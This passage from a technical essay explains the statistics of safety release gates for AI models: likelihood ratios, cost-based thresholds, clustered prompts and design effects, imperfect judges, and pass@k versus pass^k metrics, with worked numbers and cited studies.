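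The comparison reverses at higher rates, where a clean result is more surprising. If r is the safe rate divided by the unsafe rate, the two results carry equal evidence when the unsafe rate is about

ln(1/r) / (2 × n × (1 − r))

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the unsafe rate is above 1.33 in 1,000, and weaker if it is below. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether, since at an unsafe rate of 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure.

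In that last comparison, both results at 1% are evidence that the model is safe, even the single failure, because an unsafe model would fail about five of the 520 prompts and a safe one two or three. By Kaur's formula, a single failure is evidence that the model is unsafe only below twice the crossing rate, or 2.67 in 1,000. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that supports the opposite conclusion only at rates between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

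The same thing happens with the team's 3,000 trials. One failure gives a likelihood ratio of 0.45, so someone who began with even odds would now give the unsafe rate a 31% chance, compared with 18% after a clean result. Yet the confidence bound after one failure is 1.58 in 1,000, so the model fails the gate. The likelihood ratio only compares how well two rates fit the result. The gate also requires the bound to rule out every higher rate, which it can't do after one failure in 3,000 trials.

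Kaur uses this calculation to tabulate how many clean prompts are needed to support each claim, again with the safe rate at half the unsafe rate.

| Claim | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being unsafe fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False-pass probability below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
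| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A test of any size with no failures also supports the claim that the failure rate is below the calculated upper limit, though that limit may be too high to be useful.

A test that separates safe from unsafe models well needs far fewer trials. Kaur imagines an expert attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000. Three failed campaigns would cut the odds that the model is unsafe to less than a hundredth of their initial value. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failures would provide less evidence than one failure of the original campaign.

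These figures are invented for illustration. A real team would have to measure how often the campaign succeeds against a reference model known to be unsafe and against one known to be safe. Without those measurements, three failed campaigns show only that the success rate is below 63% at 95% confidence.

### Setting the standard from costs

How far the odds that a model is unsafe have to fall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Kaur defines L as the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing does no more harm on average than delaying when the odds that the model is unsafe are no more than 1/L. Those odds are the starting odds, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio must be no more than 1/(L × O₀) to justify release.

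Suppose a bad release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the team starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The likelihood ratio then has to be 0.01 or lower, which takes 9,204 clean trials at an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team instead judges from experience that only one in ten such models is unsafe, 4,813 trials are enough. If a bad release is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the team needs 18,407 trials at even odds. The number of trials at even odds rises with the logarithm of how many times worse a bad release is than a delay, so squaring that ratio doubles the number of trials.

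Under this rule, each failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and about 1,386 extra clean trials halve them again. A team that sets L = 100 and starts from even odds could therefore allow one failure in 10,590 trials or two in 11,976.

By this standard, a 95% confidence level can be quite weak. If the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, 3,000 clean trials justify release only if a bad release is no more than about 4.5 times as bad as a delay. Few people would rate serious public harm that low. But this limit depends heavily on the failure rate chosen to represent a safe model. If a safe model fails once in 10,000 trials instead of once in 2,000, the same test justifies release even if a bad release is up to 15 times as bad as a delay.

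The rule also treats all unsafe models as equally harmful, although a model that fails once in 100 trials would do about ten times as much harm as one that fails once in 1,000. And a developer eager to release can choose a low L or favourable starting odds. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes fixing the acceptable failure probability publicly before certification. It compares this to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which came from decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. A developer could likewise publish its L and starting odds, so that outsiders could dispute them before the results came in.

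### When one failure should block release

Allowing three failures makes sense only if the failures are similarly serious. Three sets of working instructions for a weapon are much worse than three mildly rude replies. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) therefore adds hard blocks to its readiness score, so that a critical safety failure stops the release however good the average is. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) expresses the same idea as a logical rule, under which a release must pass every mandatory check before its quality score counts.

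The quality gate that Zeloni and colleagues describe has a fixed list of critical failures, including leaks of personal data or secrets, any of which blocks the release even if someone has mistakenly set that check to "observe only". *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires 100% success on safety rules but lets ordinary rules meet a threshold such as 95%. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) studies gates that release a model if it passes enough of a set of tests, but it excludes mandatory requirements from that count. It treats the tests as imperfect measurements of one quality, so passing several can make up for failing another, whereas nothing makes up for missing a separate requirement.

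Statistically, a hard block is a zero-failure gate for one class of failure, and it has the same limits. For example, a team might run 7,752 trials and allow three minor failures but no severe ones. If no severe failures occurred, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that their rate is below 0.39 in 1,000. If the team can tolerate only 1 in 100,000, the block will stop a model that fails severely during the test, but a pass would not be enough to show that the model meets the limit.

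A failure that testers can reproduce also deserves more weight than its share of the count. Suppose one prompt in 7,752 produces a harmful answer, and the same prompt works in nine of ten repeats. Anyone who learns the prompt can get the answer almost every time, even though it adds only one failure to the count. The failure rate after release would depend mostly on how widely people shared the prompt.

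Reproduction matters most in a dangerous-capability gate, where one reproduced success in eliciting the harmful output should outweigh thousands of clean trials. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model can produce the harmful output under some method and that it cannot. If a testing procedure wrongly reports a reproduced success only 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 100. A clean result on ordinary prompts barely changes those odds, because a capable model might rarely show the capability without the right prompt.

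Testers should check that a failure is real and not a grading mistake or a software fault. Repeating the prompt helps, but a few clean repeats don't rule out a real failure. If the prompt triggers the failure 10% of the time, ten repeats will all come out clean in 35% of cases. The original transcript is still evidence that the model produced the output once, which is sufficient to block the release if the output is severe enough.

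## What if trials are related or graded wrongly?

The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent and that the judge never makes a mistake. Few real tests meet either condition. Writing 3,000 different prompts is slow, so the team might write 100 and collect 30 responses to each. Suppose none of the 3,000 responses is harmful. Whether the upper limit on the failure rate is still 1 in 1,000 depends on which rate the team wants to know, the average over those 100 prompts or the average over the much larger population of requests they represent.

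*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) draws this distinction for tests of AI agents. More attempts can make the estimated average on a fixed set of tasks as precise as the tester likes, but even perfect knowledge of those tasks leaves uncertainty about untested tasks in the wider population.

### The average over the fixed prompts

The 100 prompts may have very different failure rates. Call these p₁ to p₁₀₀, and their average p̄. If the responses to each prompt are independent of one another, the probability that all 3,000 are clean is

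[(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀₀)]^30

By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of 100 non-negative numbers is never larger than their average raised to the 100th power. The average of the numbers in the brackets is 1 − p̄, so

probability of no failures ≤ (1 − p̄)^3000

The right-hand side is the probability of a clean test if all 3,000 independent trials had the same failure rate. Differences between the prompts can only make a clean result less likely, so the limit of about 0.1% still holds for the average failure rate over these prompts.

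The proof needs a fresh random draw for every response. If the software returns a stored copy, or the temperature is so low that the model nearly always repeats itself, 30 responses may contain little more information than one.

A low average can also hide a bad prompt. If one prompt fails 9.5% of the time and the other 99 never fail, the test will still show no failures 5% of the time. The average failure rate is just under 0.1% when each prompt counts equally. If half of all users sent the bad prompt, the failure rate across all users would be nearly 5%.

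### The population the prompts came from

Suppose the team drew its 100 prompts at random from a large population in which 3% of prompts always produce a harmful response and the rest never do. The test has no harmful responses if the draw misses the bad 3%, which has a probability of 0.97^100, or 4.8%. Collecting 3,000 responses to each prompt instead of 30 would not change this, because a draw that misses the bad 3% contains only prompts that never fail.

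Failures are hardest to detect when each prompt either always fails or never fails. A prompt with failure rate p gives 30 clean responses with probability (1 − p)^30, which is never more than 1 − p. If the average failure rate in the population is μ, a randomly drawn prompt therefore gives 30 clean responses with probability at most 1 − μ, and 100 such prompts all do so with probability at most (1 − μ)^100. Setting this bound to 5% gives an upper limit of 2.95% on μ, however many responses the team collects for each prompt. To show that μ is below 1 in 1,000 without further assumptions, the team needs 2,995 prompts with no failures, but one response to each is enough.

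Responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, as they were for most prompts in Larsen's experiment, and prompts that always fail are an extreme case of this.

The prompts may also be related to one another because, as Kaur points out, testers often generate them from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. If the team's 100 prompts came from ten templates, and a model could fail on every prompt from a given template, the assumption-free limit would rise to 26%. The team would then learn more from one new template than from a hundred new paraphrases of the old ones.

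### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt either always fails or always passes. Most tests fall between these extremes.

Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average over M prompts with m responses each. It is

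variance = [τ² + (average of p(1 − p))/m] / M

where τ² is the variance of the failure rate between prompts. More responses shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. Since τ² equals ρμ(1 − μ), and the average of p(1 − p) equals (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ), the formula becomes

variance = [μ(1 − μ)/(M × m)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for M × m independent trials. The second is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective number of trials. With 30 responses per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the team's 3,000 responses are equivalent to about 770 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.39%.

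By this calculation, if ρ = 0.1, the team cannot reach the 2,995 effective trials it needs by collecting more responses to the same 100 prompts. As m grows, the effective number of trials approaches a limit of M/ρ, which is 1,000 here.

In a simulation, Milletarì and Kundu drew success rates for 20 tasks at random between 0 and 1 and ran each task 20 times. The correct standard error of the average was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave an estimate of 0.025, about 2.9 times too small, and this estimate kept shrinking as they added runs of the same 20 tasks.

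Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses to each prompt, 2,400 in total. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Harmful responses may cluster more or less than names do, but a team with no data of its own has little reason to assume 0.1.

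When clusters are large, even a small correlation within them can greatly increase the number of trials needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by its 14 subjects, which have about 859 questions each. For one pair of models, accounting for this grouping raised the number of questions needed to tell the two apart from 432 to 13,621. That increase implies that the differences between the two models' scores on questions in the same subject have a correlation of only about 0.04.

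### The beta-binomial alternative

The design effect is only an approximation for a zero-failure gate. It corrects the variance of an observed failure rate, but the gate depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which the variance does not determine. Kaur therefore advises against putting the effective number of trials into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. A test report should instead give both the Clopper–Pearson bound calculated from the original number of trials and a bound from a model of the clustering.

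One such model is the beta-binomial. It assumes that each prompt's failure rate comes from a Beta(a, b) distribution, with average μ = a/(a + b) and correlation ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that one prompt gives m clean responses is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

The factors get closer to 1 because each clean response makes it more likely that the prompt is safe, so the team learns less from the next one. To find the upper limit for the 100 prompts, the team raises this product to the 100th power, sets the result equal to 5% and solves for μ at a chosen ρ.

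| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Upper limit from design effect | Upper limit from beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.39% | 0.22% |
| 0.25 | 8.25 | 364 | 0.82% | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

The beta-binomial limits are lower in the middle rows, but they depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. If about 3% of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the correlation is again about 0.1, but the upper limit is 0.31% instead of 0.22%.

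The assumed distribution of failure rates across prompts matters more as the team adds responses per prompt. With 300 responses per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the beta-binomial limit falls to 0.093%, so the model passes. Under the design-effect calculation, it could not pass with any number of responses per prompt. If failures instead come from a small group of prompts that fail 10% of the time, the limit stays at about 0.30%, three times too high to pass. The team cannot tell which distribution is right from a test with no failures.

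### Why a clean test cannot estimate the correlation

A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ either. The correlation is a ratio of two variances, and both are zero when every response passes, so the ratio is undefined. The same data would fit a model whose rare failures are spread evenly across prompts or one whose failures all come from a few prompts that the team didn't draw.

The team therefore has to estimate ρ from other data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that researchers planning cluster randomised trials, which assign whole groups such as clinics to a treatment, routinely use an estimate from a pilot study. The team could run its pilot on an older model that fails some of the same prompts, collecting at least two responses to each prompt.

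An older model's ρ may differ from the new model's, though. If safety training removes the occasional failures but leaves a few prompts that fail every time, the new model will have a lower failure rate and a higher ρ. The pilot also needs enough clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites earlier work showing that the usual corrected standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and many benchmarks draw on only 2–10 sources. If a category of prompts has a single source, we cannot estimate from its data how much sources differ.

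Kaur's reporting template allows an upper bound on ρ in place of an estimate. For a gate, the team should set that bound before testing, at the high end of what it has seen in comparable tests. If it has no comparable tests, the only limit the team can defend for the wider population is the assumption-free one of about 3%.

### What the Claude 2 model card left out

Even when a test has failures, ρ can remain unknown if the developer does not report how they were distributed across prompts. For example, the Claude 2 model card reports four flagged prompts out of 328. At five responses per prompt, those four could have produced anywhere from four to twenty bad responses. If they produced four, ρ is about 0 and the 1,640 responses count as 1,640 independent trials. If they produced twenty, ρ is 1 and the responses count as 328.

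The card reports the share of bad responses for only one of the four flagged cases, and it was about half. If that means two or three out of five, and if a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 5 and 18 bad responses in total. The rate per response is then between 0.30% and 1.1%, which is still too wide a range to tell whether the model would meet a limit of, say, 0.5%.

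The count of prompts gives an upper limit for responses, because a single response can't fail more often than a set of five that contains it. Kaur calculates a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The 3.09% limit therefore applies to responses too, but it could be nearly five times too high. Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement says that the model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal red-team evaluation, but a ratio like that doesn't measure clustering. The number of bad responses for each of the four flagged prompts would have shown how clustered the failures were.

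### More prompts or more responses?

If adding a new prompt takes no more time or money than getting another response to an old one, the team should collect only one response per prompt. When responses to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 3,000 responses are equivalent to 3,000 independent trials if each has its own prompt, 1,579 if 300 prompts get ten responses each, and 769 if 100 prompts get 30 each.

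New prompts usually do cost more, because someone has to write and check them. Suppose a prompt costs C times as much as a response. M prompts with m responses each then cost M × (C + m), in units of one response. For a fixed budget, M is proportional to 1/(C + m), so the variance is proportional to

(C + m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on m. One, mρ, grows with m, and the other, C(1 − ρ)/m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

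m = √(C × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a prompt costs 100 times as much as a response and ρ is 0.1, the best number of responses per prompt is 30, which is the team's design. If a prompt costs only 10 times as much, the best number is 9 or 10. The team could then test 200 prompts with 10 responses each for the same money as 100 prompts with 30 each. It would collect a third fewer responses, but they would be worth about 1,050 independent trials instead of 769.

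This formula minimises the variance, so it is only an approximate guide for a zero-failure gate. It also depends on ρ, which the team has to assume. A higher ρ favours more prompts, so a team that is unsure of its value should err towards using more.

Depth is the better choice when the team cares only about the specific prompts being tested, such as when it checks whether a new model is still vulnerable to 20 known attacks. If the model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, a test with 30 responses has only a 26% chance of showing a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 responses. Repeated responses to the same prompt also matter for gates that require a model to succeed every time, which the next section covers.

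When two models answer the same prompts, the difficulty of each prompt affects both and largely cancels out of the comparison. *Who Gets Named* doesn't apply the design effect to its comparisons between models because that would make them look less precise than they are. The MMLU-Pro result is consistent with this because it used the correlation in the difference between two models' scores, which remains when one model is better at some subjects and worse at others.

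### A judge that misses failures

The team's judge may miss some failures. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one. If a model fails at rate p, the judge flags its responses at rate 0.8p. With no flags in n independent trials, the upper limit on 0.8p is 3/n, so the upper limit on p is 3/(0.8n). For 3,000 trials this is 0.125%, and the team would need 3,744 trials without a flag to meet its target.

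This correction is small, but it treats the 80% as known. If the judge caught 40 out of 50 known failures, its true catch rate could be as low as 66%. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the team could allow 2.5% each for the catch rate and the failure rate. The limit after 3,000 clean trials is then 3.69/(0.663 × 3,000), or 0.19%, nearly twice what the team will tolerate.

The correction also assumes that the judge's misses don't depend on the prompt. A judge that can't read a certain language might miss every harmful response in it. If the judge misses every failure on a fifth of the prompts that always fail, the assumption-free limit from 30 responses to each of 100 prompts rises from 2.95% to 2.95%/0.8, or 3.7%.

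Asking the same judge again does not help much, because a judge that gets an item wrong once will probably get it wrong again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item in the VerifyBench benchmark ten times. The correlation between repeated ratings was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Changing the instructions may work better. When Feng and colleagues combined several judging prompts on a set of toxic comments, the judge caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms than it did with either of two single prompts.

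### A judge that raises false alarms

False alarms are much more damaging when the tolerable failure rate is low. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a model that never fails will get about 30 flags in 3,000 trials. It would almost never pass a zero-failure gate, just like a model that really fails 1% of the time.

Feng and colleagues correct for this by moving the threshold. They describe the judge by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless responses it flags. If the tolerable failure rate is α, a model exactly at the limit gets flags at the rate

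α′ = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The gate then tests whether the model's flag rate is below α′. This is equivalent to testing whether the true failure rate is below α, as long as the judge flags failures more often than harmless responses.

Suppose the team's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. At a tolerable rate of 0.1%, α′ is 1.089%. A perfect model would still be flagged in 1% of trials, so the gate has to detect a difference of 0.089 percentage points. With 3,000 trials, a model passes if it gets at most 23 flags. A perfect model would pass about 11% of the time and a model at the tolerable rate about 5%, so the gate barely distinguishes between them.

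The number of trials needed follows from the normal approximation. To hold false passes to 5%, the cutoff has to be 1.645 standard errors below α′. A perfect model has an even chance of passing when that cutoff is exactly 1%:

1.645 × √(0.01089 × 0.98911/n) = 0.00089

n ≈ 37,000

A 90% chance of passing requires about 112,000 trials. With a judge that catches 80% of failures, even a 50% chance requires about 46,000. Cutting false alarms reduces the number of trials needed far more than catching extra failures does. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a judge that catches 90% of failures, a perfect model would have a 50% chance of passing after about 6,300 trials.

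### Estimating the judge's error rates

All of these numbers assume that the team knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice, people have to label a calibration set, and the team compares the judge's labels with theirs. Feng and colleagues add the uncertainty from this step to the cutoff:

cutoff = α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

Here n₁ is the number of failures in the calibration set and n₀ is the number of harmless responses. At a low tolerable rate, the factor α² makes the middle term tiny, but the last term keeps almost its full size.

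Suppose the judge flags one of 100 harmless calibration responses. The estimated FPR is then 1%, and the last term pushes the cutoff below zero, so no model can pass however many responses the judge grades. Without that term, the team could pass a dangerous model. If the true FPR were 0.5%, a model would have to fail 0.66% of the time to reach a flag rate of 1.089%, so the gate would allow more than six times the intended failure rate.

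At a tolerable failure rate of 0.1%, the calibration set would need about 34,000 harmless responses labelled by people to give a perfect model a 50% chance of passing, even with unlimited grading by the judge. Without the judge, people could run the original zero-failure gate by grading 2,995 responses, less than a tenth as many.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. For large samples, their test rejects fewer good models than one based only on the human labels if

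(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

where R is the model's true failure rate. Suppose the tolerable rate is 25%, the model fails 15% of the time and the judge catches 90% of failures. The judge helps if its false-alarm rate is 5% but not if it is 10%. For the team's limit of 0.1% and a model with half that failure rate, the same judge would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.02%.

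Their experiments are closer to the first case. In the simulations they set the tolerable rate at 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. They also tested small Qwen and Llama models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, using Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and they tested a 7-billion-parameter chat model on a set of safety prompts, using two Llama judges. The tests held false passes to about the 5% target. With a reliable judge, their method rejected considerably fewer good models than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling its two error rates, often did better still. Neither method matched a test given the judge's exact error rates.

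These results are good evidence for using calibrated judges at tolerable failure rates of several per cent or more, but not at 0.1%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare. A random calibration set of 100 responses from a model at the team's limit would also contain only 0.1 failures on average, so the team couldn't estimate the judge's catch rate. It would have to add known failures from older models or deliberate attacks, which might be easier for the judge to detect. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the calibration set to choose the judge, because the judge that scores best on it may have done so partly by luck.

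An easier way to deal with false alarms is to have people review every flag. In 3,000 trials, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 30 flags, which one person could read in an afternoon. If the reviewer correctly clears all the harmless ones, the gate can again require zero confirmed failures, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(0.9n) for a judge that catches 90% of failures. The reviewer needs a standard written before the test and should count doubtful cases as failures. Otherwise, a team that wants to release could argue that each flag is harmless. Review doesn't catch the failures that the judge misses. To measure those, the team can hide known failures among the test responses and count how many the judge flags.

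## Should a gate use pass@k or require all k trials to pass?

Suppose a model attempts the same task three times, and each attempt has a 70% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.3^3, or 97%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.7^3, or 34%. Evaluators call the 97% figure pass@3 and the 34% figure pass^3 (read "pass hat three"). For k independent attempts at a task that the model completes with probability p,

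pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score on either metric is the average over its tasks. With one attempt, both metrics equal p. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, unless p is 0 or 1. A gate that requires a score of 90% would therefore pass this model on pass@3 and fail it on pass^3.

The older metric, pass@k, comes from tests of models that write code and requires at least one of k attempts to succeed. Milletarì and Kundu credit its standard estimator to Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A programmer can run automated tests on ten candidate programs and keep one that works, so the failed ones waste only computing time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, for customer-service agents. These agents change bookings and issue refunds,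 so a customer can't run ten attempts and keep the best. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with discovering a solution and pass^k with reliability.

### Which outcome counts as a success

The right metric for a gate depends on what counts as a success. In a behaviour gate, a success is a safe response, and the gate should require all k responses to be safe. Under pass@k, a model that gives a harmful response half the time would score 99.9% at k = 10, because ten responses almost always include a safe one.

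In a dangerous-capability gate, a success is a completed harmful task. The gate should use pass@k, which counts any success in k attempts, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. An agent that breaks into a network in half of its attempts would succeed ten times in a row only 0.1% of the time, so pass^10, which requires all ten attempts to succeed, would make a very dangerous agent look almost harmless.

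Both gates do the same calculation. In any set of k trials, either every trial is safe or at least one is harmful, and never both. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1:

P(all k safe) = 1 − P(at least one of k harmful)

Requiring at least a 99% chance that 100 responses are all safe is the same as allowing at most a 1% chance that any of them is harmful, even if the responses are related. The team can therefore use software written for either pass@k or the all-k metric, as long as the team checks which outcome the software counts as a success.

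*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes pass@k as an optimistic bound on an agent's performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Its experiments used agents that fix software bugs, where success is good. When a gate tests for a dangerous capability, success is bad, so the labels are reversed and pass@k is the cautious choice.

Pass@k is more cautious when a misuser can't recognise a success. A hacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, but someone with ten recipes for a toxin, only one of them correct, may have no way to tell which it is. In that case, pass@10 overstates how much the model has helped.

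The same product can need both metrics. Suppose an AI travel agent makes up to three attempts at a booking, checking after each whether it went through. The customer cares whether any attempt succeeds, so pass@3 is a fair measure of usefulness. But each attempt could charge the wrong card, so the safety requirement has to hold on all three.

When one score combines usefulness and safety, pass@k can hide unsafe runs. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks and runs each task three times. 86 of the tasks list forbidden actions, and taking any of them reduces that run's score to zero. An agent that takes a forbidden action in two runs and completes the task properly in the third still passes under pass@3, but fails under pass^3, which requires all three runs to pass.

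### Estimating the metrics from n trials

Suppose the team runs a task n times and sees c successes. To estimate pass^k, it can consider every possible group of k trials among the n. There are C(n, k) such groups, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. Groups with only failures number C(n − c, k). The estimates, which Yao and colleagues average over tasks, are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

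Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true value over many repetitions of the test. Each group has k independent trials, so the chance that all k succeed is p^k, and averaging over groups doesn't change the expected value.

With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 8, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate, a shortcut that puts the observed success rate straight into the formula for pass^k, gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

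The plug-in estimate is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu explain that it is equivalent to drawing the k trials with replacement, so the same success can count more than once. Also, when the observed success rate is raised to the eighth power, a rate above the true one increases the estimate more than an equally large shortfall decreases it. If the true success rate is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, but the plug-in estimate averages 28.7% over repeated ten-trial tests.

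At a true success rate of 80%, the unbiased estimate averages 16.8%, but any single result may be far off. With ten trials and k = 8, the estimate can take only four values: 0% for seven or fewer successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. It is 2.2% or less in 62% of tests and 100% in 11%. Its standard deviation is 30 percentage points, compared with 29 for the plug-in estimate, so accepting the plug-in estimate's bias gains almost no precision.

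Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the unbiased estimate:

variance = Σ [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), for r from 1 to k

The fraction is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k trials share exactly r trials. When n is only slightly larger than k, any two groups share most of their trials, so averaging over groups removes little noise. With 100 trials instead of ten, the standard deviation in this example falls to about 7 points and the plug-in estimate's bias to about 1 point.

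Averaging over tasks reduces noise but not bias. On 500 tasks like this one, with ten trials each, the unbiased average would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but the plug-in average would still be about 12 points too high. The plug-in method's errors favour release, because it overestimates the chance that all k responses are safe and underestimates the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds.

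Neither estimate is enough for a gate that depends on a single task, because a perfect record leaves a lot of uncertainty. The estimated standard error is then zero, as with the usual error bar, so the team again needs the Clopper–Pearson bound. After n clean trials of one prompt, the 95% lower limit on the chance of a clean response is 0.05^(1/n), so the lower limit on the chance of k clean responses in a row is

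0.05^(k/n)

If all n trials of a prompt are safe, the 95% lower confidence bound on pass^k is 5% when k equals n, however large n is. Twenty safe responses out of twenty give a pass^20 estimate of 100%, but they can't rule out a true pass^20 of only 5%. In a capability gate, twenty failed attacks likewise can't rule out a 95% chance that the next twenty will include a success. To show with 95% confidence that k responses to a prompt will all be safe at least 90% of the time, the team needs about 28.4 × k trials, all of them safe, or 569 for k = 20.

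### Equal averages can hide different risks

Two models can have the same average failure rate and very different all-k scores. Suppose model A always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest, while model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Someone picks a prompt at random and sends it k times. The chance that every response is safe is:

| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
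| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.004% |

The intra-cluster correlation is 1 for model A and 0 for model B.

Model A is not necessarily safer than model B. If each user repeats one random prompt 100 times, both models produce an average of one failure per user. With model A, 1% of users see 100 failures and the rest see none, while with model B, 63% of users see at least one. Model A's failures are also reproducible, so people can share the prompts that cause them.

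The gap disappears if each user sends 100 different random prompts instead of repeating one. Each prompt then has a 1% chance of failing with either model, so the chance of 100 safe responses is 37% for both. All-k scores on repeated prompts are therefore a good guide to what happens when people retry a request, but can be a poor guide to long and varied use.

An overall average success rate isn't enough to calculate an all-k score (pass^k). Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Putting 35% into the formulas gives a pass^3 of 4.3% and a pass@3 of 72.5%. Calculating each task separately and then averaging gives 13.4% and 61.4%. For any k above 1, differences in success rate between tasks always make the average pass^k higher, and the average pass@k lower, than the values calculated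 from the overall average.

This lets us check a pair of figures that has circulated without a clear origin. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%. It attributes these figures to "empirical testing" but names no model, set of tasks or number of trials. They are the same as the figures at the start of this section for an agent that succeeds exactly 70% of the time.

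Exact values of 97.3% and 34.3% are impossible if some tasks are harder than others. An average of cubes can't be smaller than the cube of the average, so a pass^3 of 34.3% means the average success rate is at most 70%. A pass@3 of 97.3% means all three attempts fail 2.7% of the time, so by the same argument the average failure rate is at most 30%. Both can be true only if the agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task. Rounding allows modest differences between tasks, but real benchmarks vary much more than that. The pair illustrates the two formulas, but citing it as a measurement would require a primary source.

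### What repeated runs of agents have found

In an early measurement from 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then one of the best models available, completed about 61% of attempts at τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. When given eight attempts at each task, it succeeded every time on only about 25% of the tasks. Researchers have since found the same kind of drop in newer agents.

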